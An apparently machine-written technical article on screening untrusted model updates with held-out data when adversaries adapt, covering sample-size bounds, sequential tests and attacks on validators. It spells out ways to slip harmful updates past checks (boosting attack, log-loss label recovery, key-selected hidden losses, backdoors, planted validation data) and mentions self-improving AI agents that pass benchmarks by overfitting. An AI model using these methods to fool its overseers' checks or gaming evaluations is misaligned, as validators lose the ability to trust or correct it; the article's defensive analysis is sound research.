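# Screening model updates on held-out data when the adversary adapts

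## Screening untrusted model updates: the task and the adversary

Many machine-learning models are built by more than one party. Phones and hospitals contribute to a shared model without sharing their data, strangers lend computing power to a training run over the internet, companies buy models that somebody else trained, and AI agents rewrite the code that trains the next version. In each case one party, the validator, must decide whether to adopt a change that it did not make and cannot fully inspect. The word "update" covers all such changes: a gradient (a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters), a set of new weights, a batch of training data, or an edit to training code.

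Screening on held-out data is the most direct way to decide whether to adopt an update. The validator keeps back a set of labelled examples, the held-out set, measures how the model performs on them with the update in place, and adopts the update if the result is good enough. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the textbook workflow, in which a developer uses the final test set only once. But a validator who receives updates for weeks uses the same set hundreds or thousands of times, and the sources of the updates can learn from every decision. An adaptive adversary is a hostile source that chooses each update based on earlier decisions, while a static adversary fixes all its updates before the process begins.

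### One round of screening

A round has six steps.

1. The validator makes the current model available to the sources.
2. A source prepares an update and submits it.
3. The validator freezes the submission, applies it to a copy of the current model, and runs the copy on the held-out set.
4. The validator computes a score, usually the difference in performance between the copy and the current model.
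5. An acceptance rule turns the score into a decision to accept or reject.
6. The validator publishes the resulting model, with or without the update, and the next round starts from there.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) uses the simplest form of the score, which is accuracy on 1,000 validation examples after the update minus accuracy on the same examples before it. The paper compares each score with the median score of the round. It calls a rule that accepts every non-negative score brittle, because an honest source whose data differ from the validator's can send a useful update that lowers accuracy on the validator's examples when applied alone.

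Other rules are stricter. In *Try Before You Evolve* (2026), a study of AI agents that rewrite the training code of recommender systems, a new recipe replaces its parent only if the gain on validation data exceeds a fixed margin. Such a margin rejects honest updates with small benefits, which make up most honest updates when training proceeds in many small steps. A rule that allows a slight loss accepts these updates, but it also lets a hostile source cause a loss of the same size. The largest loss the rule allows is called the tolerance.

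### Where validators use it

In federated learning, participants train on their own private data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which may test them before combining them. *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) lists such filtering as one of the three main defences against poisoned updates, and notes that it usually needs clean data that the server may not have. Open training networks have no list of known participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that let anyone register, scored contributions by the change in loss, and trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The buyer of a trained or fine-tuned model checks it once, at delivery, and accepts it if its accuracy on a private validation set meets an agreed target.

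The newest setting is AI agents that edit training code. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of using such an agent in Amazon's book recommendation pipeline. The agent modifies the training script, runs it, and keeps or discards the change according to a held-out metric. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a similar loop at LinkedIn, except that the final decision depends on explicit checks and engineers. An agent that keeps whatever raises the score adapts to the held-out set just as an attacker would, so the same statistical problem arises even without malicious intent.

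### An example with numbers

Suppose a validator screens 1,000 model updates, one per round, using 10,000 held-out examples. One adversary sends 50 of the updates (5%), and honest sources send the other 950. The validator counts wrong answers and aims to reject any update that raises the model's error rate by more than one percentage point. This tolerance equals 100 additional mistakes on the held-out set, since each example accounts for 0.01 percentage points.

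These figures are within the range researchers use. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran self-improving agents for 200 rounds against evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples on most of their tasks. A thousand rounds is a short run for the open networks.

### True loss and measured loss

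Let h be a model, and let ℓ(h(x), y) be the penalty for its output on an input x whose correct label is y. The true loss is the average penalty over the whole data distribution:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the whole distribution. The measured loss is the average over the n examples of the held-out set S:

L_S(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a right answer 0, L(h) and L_S(h) are both error rates. The validator cares about L(h) but sees only L_S(h).

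The measured loss is usually a good estimate of L(h) if the source chooses h without any influence from the held-out examples. The n penalties are then independent draws from a single distribution with mean L(h), and the average of many such draws is seldom far from that mean. This argument fails if the held-out examples influenced the choice of h. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the average of a function over a sample concentrates around its expectation when the function is fixed, but need not do so when the function depends on the sample.

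In an extreme case, a source with a copy of the held-out set could submit a model that looks up each input there, returns the stored label if it finds one, and otherwise answers wrongly. Its error rate would be zero on the 10,000 held-out examples and close to 100% on new inputs, which almost never match a stored one. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prove a similar result for AI agents that carry out statistical tests. A version of an agent can pass the benchmark by copying a sound analysis on every stored test case, yet make a false discovery on every new dataset that contains nothing to discover.

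The source can do this without stealing the data, because scores carry some of the same information. As evidence, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions in 2015. Entrants submitted model after model, saw each one's score on a fixed test set, and revised. When the organisers finally scored the best entries on fresh data, they frequently found significant overfitting to the reused set. Bertran and colleagues point to later studies in which heavily reused benchmarks stayed informative, but that finding is much less reassuring when a source wants a worse model than when researchers want a better one.

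In a series of rounds, the first update meets the independence condition, but later ones may not, because their source has seen the first one's outcome. A validator can restore the condition by drawing new examples after the source has committed to its update. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on agents that rely on learned models of their environment, proves that a check on fresh samples stays valid whatever happened in earlier rounds, though the failure probabilities of the separate rounds still add up.

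### What the adversary sees

A validator reveals the most when it returns the score itself. Accuracy on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so a full-precision score carries up to about 13 bits of information about the held-out set. A more careful validator returns one bit, accepted or rejected. Bertran and colleagues tested one-bit feedback with AI research agents, telling them only whether each model had improved on the best so far. The agents did at least as well as with full scores, so honest sources seem to lose little when the validator reveals less.

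Even a validator that returns nothing still has to publish a model, and the published model shows what it accepted. A source that knows its own update can look for it in the difference between one published model and the next. In federated learning, the server routinely sends the combined model back to all participants, as Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Sun, Zeng and colleagues make the same objection to earlier safeguards for self-improving agents, arguing that restricting feedback does not by itself account for what the promotion decisions reveal.

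*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open network in which unvetted participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant uploads its updates to storage that the others can read, and the validator broadcasts which updates it has selected, because everyone must apply the same ones to keep their copies of the model identical. An attacker in such a network can therefore study the validator's verdicts on other participants' updates as well as on its own. Withholding the model would stop this, but then participants could no longer compute useful updates to it.

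Adversaries also differ in what they know at the start. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing, with grey-box attackers in between. The adversary in the numerical example is close to white-box. It knows the current model, the acceptance rule and the kind of data the validator uses, and lacks only the held-out examples themselves. NIST calls an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defences, but an adaptive adversary here also reacts to the defence's earlier decisions. Raj and colleagues connect the two senses, noting that an adversary can move from black-box to white-box knowledge over repeated training rounds.

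### What it controls

Three of the attacker capabilities that NIST lists correspond to kinds of update: control of training data, model parameters, and source code. When screening is repeated, it also matters how many identities the adversary holds and what share of the updates it sends.

Many sanctions apply to a single identity, so it matters how many identities an adversary controls. If a validator bans a source after one rejected update, an adversary with one identity can fail only once, but an adversary with 50 can fail 50 times and pool what it learns. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, nothing stopped a user from registering several times, so Lidin and colleagues made rewards grow with the square of a participant's relative score to make one strong entry pay better than several weak ones. This discourages people who want money but does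 little to stop an attacker who is willing to lose some.

Researchers often assume that attackers supply more than 5% of updates. In the peer-relative screening study, for example, attackers made up 20% of the participants, and their proportion among those selected varied from round to round. Even small shares matter. The 1.2-billion-parameter run averaged the updates of the 15 best-scoring participants with equal weight, so a single attacker among them would have supplied about 7% of that round's step.

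### What it wants

An adversary may want to make the model perform worse overall. NIST classes this as an availability attack, and much of the federated-learning literature calls it untargeted. This is the aim that held-out data can best expose, because the harm shows up in the average that the validator computes.

A targeted attack makes the model fail on particular inputs or a particular task without affecting the rest. A backdoor is a narrower attack in which the unwanted behaviour appears only on inputs that carry a trigger known to the attacker. The standard early demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which a classifier of US street signs mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was present. The attacker must be able to influence the model's training and also place the trigger in the deployed model's inputs, for example by putting a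 sticker on a sign.

Finally, an adversary may want rewards it hasn't earned. The open networks pay participants in tokens of real value, and Lidin and colleagues describe two ways to collect them without doing the work. A participant can copy another's update before the round closes, or register several times and submit the same update. To detect this, Lidin and colleagues assign each participant its own portion of data and check whether its update helps more on that portion than on random data. This kind of adversary isn't trying to harm the model, and its copied update may even improve it. But its income depends on its score, so it has good reason to find out what the validator measures.

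### Four ways to fail

The first way is to have too little data. A measured loss varies by chance, and it varies more on a smaller set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a report on self-improving agents, most held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the score by between 12 and 25 percentage points, and the score showed little except gross failure. Ten thousand examples make a single decision far steadier, but an adversary can submit many updates. Sun, Zeng and Wang note that if each harmful update passes by luck with probability η, independently of the others, then at least one of G such updates passes with probability 1 − (1 − η)^G. With η at 1% and the 50 hostile updates in the example, this probability is 39%.

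Fresh data does not remove that risk, since the formula already assumes new data for every check. A lower chance of error in each decision does reduce it, but requires more data or a stricter rule. Sun, Zeng and Wang make the permitted chance of error inversely proportional to the square of the update number, so the total stays below a fixed limit however many updates arrive. In their setting, the data needed for each check then grows only with the logarithm of the update number.

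Fresh data does solve the problem of leakage through the answers, because whatever the adversary has learned about old held-out examples is no use against examples drawn after it has committed to its update. But at 10,000 new examples a round, the validator in the example would need ten million labelled examples over 1,000 rounds. If it instead divided its existing 10,000 among the rounds, it would avoid leakage but have too little data, since each decision would rest on ten examples, each worth ten percentage points. Sun, Zeng and Wang avoid this problem because they can simulate datasets for which the right answer is known. A validator that needs people to label photographs or grade text cannot, so it has a reason to look for ways to reuse a held-out set safely.

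Harm can also accumulate when every decision is correct. Suppose each of the 50 hostile updates raises the true error rate by 0.9 points. Each is within the tolerance, so even a validator with perfect measurements of the true loss would accept them all. Together they could add 45 points, less whatever the honest updates repair. Testing on fresh data doesn't prevent this, because each increase is within the tolerance even when measured accurately. Comparing every candidate with a fixed early model instead of the current one limits the total increase, but it lets the adversary undo any progress the honest sources have made since. Wang and colleagues mention attacks of this general type, which steer a shared model towards low accuracy over several rounds.

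The remaining failure is that screening can miss harm on inputs absent from the held-out data. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the buyer accepts a model if its accuracy on private validation data reaches a target. The attacker never sees those data and does not need to. In their street-sign experiments, the backdoored network lost less than 1% accuracy on clean images, which would pass a tolerance of one point. The validator's photographs show none of the stickers that trigger the backdoor, and fresh photographs from the same streets would show none either. They contrast this with an earlier attack on collaborative training, where poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A validation set would probably have exposed that attack. Even when the held-out set contains the affected inputs, an average can dilute the errors. If one class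 makes up 0.5% of the data, a model that gets every member of it wrong loses at most half a point, and the validator in the example accepts the update.

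## How much held-out data one decision needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured loss is likely to fall from the true loss. For a model h whose penalties lie between 0 and 1,

Pr(|L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n)

The left side is the probability that the measured loss L_S(h) and the true loss L(h) differ by more than ε. The right side is an upper limit on that probability, which shrinks exponentially as the number of held-out examples, n, grows. The inequality holds for any model and any data distribution, as long as the examples are independent and had no influence on the choice of h.

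A validator that makes T decisions has T chances of a bad measurement. The union bound covers them all: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The right side therefore becomes 2T · exp(−2ε²n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine-learning competitions, give this combined bound for models whose makers fixed them independently of the sample. It also holds for adaptive updates if every round uses fresh data. Let δ be the acceptable chance of even one bad measurement in the whole process. Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for n gives

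n = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the validator's measurements in the example must all be within one percentage point of the truth across 1,000 rounds, with 95% confidence. Then T is 1,000, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 40,000 is 10.6, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 53,000 examples a round, or 53 million in all. The validator's 10,000 examples would give a precision of only 2.3 points.

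The number of rounds adds little to the size of each sample. A single decision would need 18,400 examples, so a thousandfold increase in T less than triples n. Precision has a larger effect, since halving ε quadruples n. The total is so large mainly because each round needs its own sample. Against a static adversary, the same 53,000 examples would serve for all 1,000 rounds. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared methods of reuse with a baseline of fresh data for every round. They found that the worst-case guarantees for reuse beat this baseline only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large.

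### Comparing the two models on the same examples

The figure of 53,000 is for measuring one model, but the validator's decision depends on the difference between two. On each example the change in penalty can be anything from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as for one model's penalty, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many examples, about 212,000 a round. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar increase for a system that tests each new version of a model before release. For 32 versions, a one-point error and 99.99% reliability, the baseline method needed 63,381 labels to measure a version's accuracy and 267,385 to measure its gain over the previous version.

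Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two models disagree almost everywhere. A single step in a long training run usually changes few answers. Let dᵢ be 1 if the new model gets example i wrong where the old one was right, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The average of the dᵢ is the measured change in error rate. If the models differ in correctness on a share p of the data, the variance of dᵢ is at most p, which is small when p is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons of this kind. For a one-sided test of models that always give the same answer to the same input, it becomes approximately

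n = (z_α + z_β)² · p / Δ²

Here Δ is the loss the validator wants to detect, α is the chance of rejecting an update that does no harm on average, and β is the chance of missing a loss of Δ. The symbol z_α is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α.

To keep the chance of any false rejection in 1,000 rounds at 5%, α must be 0.00005, which makes z_α 3.89. For a 95% chance of catching a one-point loss (95% power), z_β is 1.64. With p at 2% and Δ at one point, the formula gives about 6,100 examples a round, or 6.1 million in all, roughly a ninth of the earlier total.

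This saving comes partly from a weaker guarantee. The 53,000 examples make every measurement accurate with 95% probability, while the 6,100 give a 95% chance of catching any one harmful update. If the adversary sends 50 updates that each make the model one point worse, two or three will probably pass, and there is a 92% chance that at least one does. Setting β to 0.00005 as well raises the requirement to 12,100 examples. That figure still relies on the normal approximation, which is least reliable for such rare events. Renggli and colleagues instead use Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance into account and holds at every sample size. Here it requires about 17,100 examples.

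### Where to set the threshold

The threshold for rejecting an update has to be lower than the tolerance, which is 100 additional mistakes in the example. With a threshold of 100, the screen would accept about half of the updates whose true accuracy loss is exactly one point, because chance puts half of the measurements below the true value. With 2% disagreement, the standard deviation of the net number of new mistakes is about 14, which gives these expected results.

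| Reject above this many net new mistakes | Harmless updates rejected, of 950 | One-point losses accepted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | almost none |
| 25 | 37 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 75 | almost none | 2 |
| 100 | almost none | 25 |

A threshold of 50 does well on both counts only because the table contains just two kinds of update. An honest update that truly lowers the score on the validator's data by 0.3 points, perhaps because its source has different data, fails about 8% of the time at this threshold. A hostile update that lowers the score by half a point passes half the time, and an adversary can send many of them.

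With less data, the validator must choose which error to risk. False rejections waste useful work and can drive honest contributors away. If the validator sets the threshold at 25 and bans a source after one rejection, an honest source that sends 20 harmless updates has a 54% chance of being banned. False acceptances let harmful updates into the model, and later updates build on them. Renggli and colleagues' system computes a confidence interval for the quantity under test and returns true, false or unknown. The user decides in advance whether unknown means accept or reject. For a validator facing an adversary, rejecting the unknown cases is safer, as long as rejection carries no penalty beyond the loss of that update.

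### Updates that change many answers

The 2% disagreement rate is an assumption, and whoever supplies an update can make it false. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that replacing a 90% accurate model with a 91% accurate one can change as few as 1% of predictions or as many as 19%. At 20% disagreement, the formula requires 61,000 examples instead of 6,100.

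An adversary can exploit a fixed threshold by deliberately adding noise. Suppose its update lowers accuracy by one point on average but also changes many other answers, so that disagreement rises to 20%. The standard deviation on 10,000 examples rises from 14 mistakes to 45. With the threshold still at 50 mistakes, each such update has a 13% chance of passing, and six or seven of the 50 updates would get through.

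One remedy is to limit how many answers an update may change. Renggli and colleagues check this before they test accuracy, and the check needs no labels because it only compares the two models' outputs. Another remedy is to make the threshold depend on the measured disagreement, for instance by accepting an update only if its measured loss in accuracy plus 3.5 standard errors is below one point. At 2% disagreement, this gives a threshold of 50 mistakes. At 20%, the update must fix 58 more mistakes than it makes. The attacker then gains nothing from noise, but an honest update that changes 20% of the answers without improving accuracy fails about nine times in ten.

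Language models that sample their answers can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time this is 0.09, more than four times the figure in the example, and the requirement rises from 6,100 to about 27,600. Averaging several answers to each question removes much of this noise, and it takes more computing time but no extra labels. In one comparison of training runs that began from the same checkpoint, Wang estimated that averaging 36 answers would cut the standard error to about a quarter, the same reduction as using sixteen times as many questions.

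All these figures also hold only if the examples are independent. Benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages, and a model that fails one tends to fail the others. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. A validator with such data would need nine times as many questions for the same precision.

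### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes data when an update is plainly good or bad. The validator could instead score examples one at a time and stop once the evidence is clear, but ordinary tests are not valid when used this way. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) explain in *Always Valid Inference* that checking an ordinary p-value after every observation, and stopping as soon as it falls below the significance threshold, can more than double the rate of false alarms within 10,000 observations. With no limit on the number of observations, a false alarm is certain. They define an always-valid p-value as one whose error guarantee holds no matter when the user stops.

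E-values are another way to get this guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the payoff of a bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with one unit and reinvests everything at fair odds has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

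To accept an update, a validator needs evidence against the hypothesis that it costs a point or more. It can multiply together one factor per example:

1 + λ(0.01 − dᵢ)

The bet size λ is between 0 and 1. If the true loss is at least one point, each factor has an expected value of at most 1. The validator accepts once the product reaches 20,000, which corresponds to an α of 0.00005. A parallel product with factors 1 + λdᵢ tests the hypothesis that the update does no harm, and the validator rejects if this product reaches 20,000 first. With 2% disagreement and λ at 0.42, accepting an update that changes nothing on average takes about 4,400 examples, and rejecting one that loses a point takes about 3,900. The fixed-size test with the same error rates needed 12,100. The guarantee also holds under the noise attack because it does not depend on the disagreement rate, though extra noise makes the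 evidence build up more slowly.

Savings of this size are typical. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) proves that Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s reduces the average sample by 36% to 75%, and by more at higher precision. But the saving depends on the true effect. In a worked example in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a fixed test needed 280 observations. The sequential test averaged 138 when there was no effect and 139 when the effect had the expected size, but 234 when it was about half that size. An adversary can therefore waste the validator's data by aiming for losses between zero and the expected size, so the validator needs to set a maximum sample size and reject any update that is still undecided at that point.

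The test must also be able to stop early for harmless updates, not only for harmful ones. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) reports that, when there was no effect, a common sequential test that stops only when it finds an effect used about 2.5 times as much data as a test that could also stop for lack of one. Most updates in the example are harmless, so a validator that stopped early only for harm would save very little data.

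The sequential tests described by Ramdas and colleagues do not require identically distributed observations, but each bet must still be fixed before the next observation arrives, and the hypothesis must still limit the expected payoff given everything seen so far. The validator therefore has to freeze the update before scoring starts and draw examples in an order the source cannot influence. These tests allow the validator to look at the results repeatedly, but not to test the next update on the same examples. Unscored examples remain fresh, so stopping early leaves more for later rounds.

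### Scoring by subgroup

Suppose 1% of the data come from one group, such as speakers of a particular language. About 100 of the 10,000 held-out examples then come from that group. An update that makes 40 correct answers in this group wrong and changes nothing else is below the threshold of 50 added mistakes. If the adversary also corrects 40 mistakes elsewhere, the measured change is zero.

Even without an adversary, updates that raise average accuracy often fail on problems the previous version solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of several open language models. The newer versions were more accurate on average, but on one set of programming problems, each failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved.

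The validator can score each group separately, but the sample-size formula then applies to the group alone. With the same one-point tolerance and 2% disagreement, the validator needs 6,100 members of the group, which would take 610,000 random examples to find. A looser standard is more realistic. To detect a ten-point loss when the models disagree on 20% of the group's examples, the validator needs about 610 members, or 61,000 random examples. With only 100 members and α still at 0.00005, the validator could reject the update only if the measured loss exceeded 17 points.

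Sampling the group directly takes far fewer labels, if the validator can recognise its members before labelling them. The validator can collect 610 examples from the group and weight them down when it computes the overall average. Each further group adds another test in every round, but by the union bound, each of 100 groups needs only about 40% more examples than it would alone. Choosing the groups is harder, because separate scores protect only the groups the validator lists, and a backdoor's trigger defines a group that only the attacker knows.

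### Where fresh data comes from

Labels usually cost more than inputs, and paired comparison reduces the number of labels even more than the number of examples. When the two models give the same answer, dᵢ is zero whatever the correct answer is, so the example doesn't need a label. Renggli and colleagues therefore label only the examples on which the models disagree. In the example, a round with 12,100 inputs would need about 240 labels, and 1,000 rounds would need about 242,000, compared with 53 million under the first calculation. At two seconds a label, which Renggli and colleagues assume for simple tasks, labeling would take 134 hours instead of 29,000. If each label takes an expert ten minutes, the 242,000 labels would take 40,000 hours. The validator would still need 12 million fresh inputs for the 1,000 rounds.

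AI judges are cheaper than experts, but their mistakes add error to the measured loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a validator's pipeline has the same problem, the validator needs roughly three to six times as many examples as the reported standard errors suggest.

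Inputs can come from a private stockpile, the system's users or the contributors. A stockpile is the easiest to protect, but it runs out and becomes outdated. Renggli and colleagues assume that the distribution stays the same while a pool of inputs lasts. Data from users stay current, but anyone who can open an account can add to them.

The calculations above assume that the adversary cannot influence the held-out data. Suppose it plants 100 examples in a set of 10,000, and its update is right on all 100 while the current model is wrong. These cancel 100 real mistakes, so a one-point loss measures as zero. Collecting more data does not help if the planted share stays at 1%. Drawing the data after the adversary has committed to its update does not help either, because the adversary can then design the examples to suit the update. Labelling only the disagreements makes the check easier to corrupt.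 With 10,000 examples and 2% disagreement, a one-point loss consists of about 150 new mistakes and 50 repairs. If a dishonest labeller marks the new model's answer as correct on 50 of those mistakes, they count as repairs and the two totals become equal.

A validator can reduce this risk by never scoring a source on data that source supplied and by limiting how much data any one supplier contributes. Both measures depend on knowing who the suppliers are, but an adversary with many identities can submit updates under one name and data under another. In an open network, the validator therefore needs inputs and labels from people who cannot send it updates.

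## How repeated checks leak the held-out set

Against a static adversary, 53,000 held-out examples are enough for 1,000 models, because the union bound sums only 1,000 small probabilities. An adaptive adversary also submits 1,000 models, but it chooses them using earlier answers that depend on the held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to each one.

The union bound still holds if it covers every model the adversary might have submitted. Blum and Hardt arrange these models in a tree. The first submission is the root, each possible answer leads to a different second submission, and so on. If the validator answers only "accept" or "reject", the tree for 1,000 rounds contains about 2^1,000 models. With 10,000 examples, a union bound over that many models guarantees accuracy only to within 19 points, compared with 2.3 points for 1,000 fixed models. If the validator returns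 exact scores, each submission has 10,001 possible successors, and the guarantee widens to a useless 68 points.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt also describe a simple attack that shows the weakness can be exploited, which the weak guarantee alone doesn't prove. In the attack, the hidden labels are zeros and ones, as in a competition where entrants must label a test set.

1. The adversary makes k lists of random labels.
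2. It submits each list and sees the score.
3. It keeps the lists that scored at least 50%.
4. It submits one more list, in which each label is the majority vote of the lists it kept.

A random list matches half the hidden labels on average, but some lists match slightly more by chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability two thirds, the measured accuracy of the final list exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), where n is the number of scored labels. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because it is built from random guesses.

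Blum and Hardt's experiment used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the score, and the attack did not need to know which ones. Under Kaggle's usual scoring, the reported result became more misleading as submissions increased. On the other 8,000 labels, the attack's final list of labels did no better than chance. The Ladder, a scoring rule they propose instead, showed only a small bias.

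The size of the effect is easy to work out for 1,000 guesses at 10,000 labels:

- The number of correct labels in a random list has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, or 0.5 percentage points.
- About 500 lists score above 50%. Their average accuracy is 50.4%, because the upper half of a normal distribution lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.
- On any one example, about 252 of the 500 votes are therefore correct on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2.
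- The majority is right when more than 250 votes are. The mean is 0.18 standard deviations above that line, which gives a probability of 57%.

After 1,000 guesses, the validator would report an accuracy of about 57% for a classifier whose true accuracy is 50%. Four thousand guesses would raise the figure to 64%. An adversary that also uses the low-scoring lists, by reversing their labels, would reach 60% with only 1,000 guesses.

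Competition entrants have the test inputs, so they can submit lists of guesses. A source that submits models does not need the inputs, because its model can use a secret key to compute a random-looking bit from each input it receives. Each new key gives a new guess at the whole held-out set.

### Hiding a loss inside a good model

A validator would never adopt a model that guesses at random on every input, so an adversary can confine the guessing to a small part of the inputs. Suppose the labels in the running example are binary and the current model is right 90% of the time. The adversary uses a secret key to pick out 2.5% of all inputs and submits updates that answer at random on those inputs and change nothing else. Each update lowers true accuracy by one percentage point, because accuracy on the affected inputs falls from 90% to 50%. On the held-out set, the updates add 100 mistakes on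 average, so a validator with a threshold of 50 rejects practically all of them.

If the validator returns exact scores, however, the adversary can submit random answers in 49 of its 50 updates and learn from the rejections. It weights each set of answers by its score and submits the combination as its last update. About 250 held-out examples fall in the affected region, and the combined answers should be right on about 167 of them instead of 125. The measured loss drops to about 58 mistakes, so the update passes roughly one time in four, although its true loss is still one point.

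With so few updates, the adversary would do more damage by sending updates that each lose half a point, since half of those pass even if it has learned nothing about the held-out set. Leakage becomes a bigger threat when the adversary can collect more answers from the check.

This can happen to honest developers too. Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst who looks for a linear model in pure noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then adds up the attributes, flipping the sign of those with negative averages. With 1,000 attributes and 10,000 examples, the resulting model has an average output of 0.25 standard deviations on the sample, although its true average is zero.

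### Reading labels from precise scores

Log-loss, a common score for models that output probabilities, can reveal which answers were right, whereas an error rate shows only how many. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A source that gives every possible label a different probability can work backwards from the score to the correct labels.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two test items and three possible labels. The contestant assigns the first two labels probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ for the first item, and e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴ for the second. The third label gets the remaining probability for each item. If the reported loss is 3, the correct label must be the first for item one and the second for item two, because (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and no other combination gives that result.

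Whitehill tried this in the first stage of a 2017 Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images and three possible labels. Most submissions probed four or six labels at a time. In fewer than 100 submissions, Whitehill recovered all 512 labels and reached a perfect score, ranking fourth of 848 without training a classifier. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021), Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that a single score is enough to recover every label if numerical precision is unlimited. They also give attacks that work with limited precision and with noise added to the scores.

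Kaggle allowed five submissions a day, and competitions of this kind often don't let predicted probabilities be exactly zero or one, which limits how many labels one score can reveal. These measures slowed the attack but did not stop it. Kaggle's existing rules did protect the final ranking, because they based it on a larger test set, three quarters of which had not been used in any earlier score. Whitehill fell to 225th place in that ranking.

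The attack also depended on having the test images, since the contestant had to choose a separate prediction for each one. Keeping the validator's inputs private prevents this attack, but the validator is still vulnerable to the boosting attack.

### How many answers a held-out set can give

A model's error rate is the answer to a statistical query, which is a request for the average of a bounded function over the data distribution. A mechanism is any procedure that holds n examples and answers such queries. Researchers in adaptive data analysis study how many queries a mechanism can answer accurately when each query may depend on earlier answers.

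A mechanism that reports plain averages over n held-out examples can answer only about n queries. Dwork and colleagues point out that a single adaptive step can defeat it. An adversary can fix roughly n queries in advance, use the answers to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, and then ask a question on which that dataset is unrepresentative. Adding independent random noise to each answer raises the limit to about n² queries.

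For 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million, but this figure assumes a generous tolerance. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018) shows that, for a broad class of methods, answering k adaptive queries with an error of at most ε requires about √k/ε² examples, so n examples support about n²ε⁴ queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 queries at a tolerance of ten points but only one at a tolerance of one point. For 1,000 answers accurate to one point, a validator would need about 316,000 examples before constants, which is more than a static adversary would require but far less than 53 million.

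At least in the worst case, no efficient mechanism can do much better than adding noise. A mechanism is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no such mechanism can answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014). Both results assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie modern cryptography. Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even if the mechanism's answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, may be off by 0.99, and by more than that on almost half of the queries.

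In the proof, the adversary builds a distribution over 2,000n items, each with an index number and a secret encryption key. The mechanism receives n of these items at random. Every query assigns 1 or −1 to each item, but the adversary encrypts each value with that item's key, so the mechanism can read only the values of the items it holds and has to base its answer on them.

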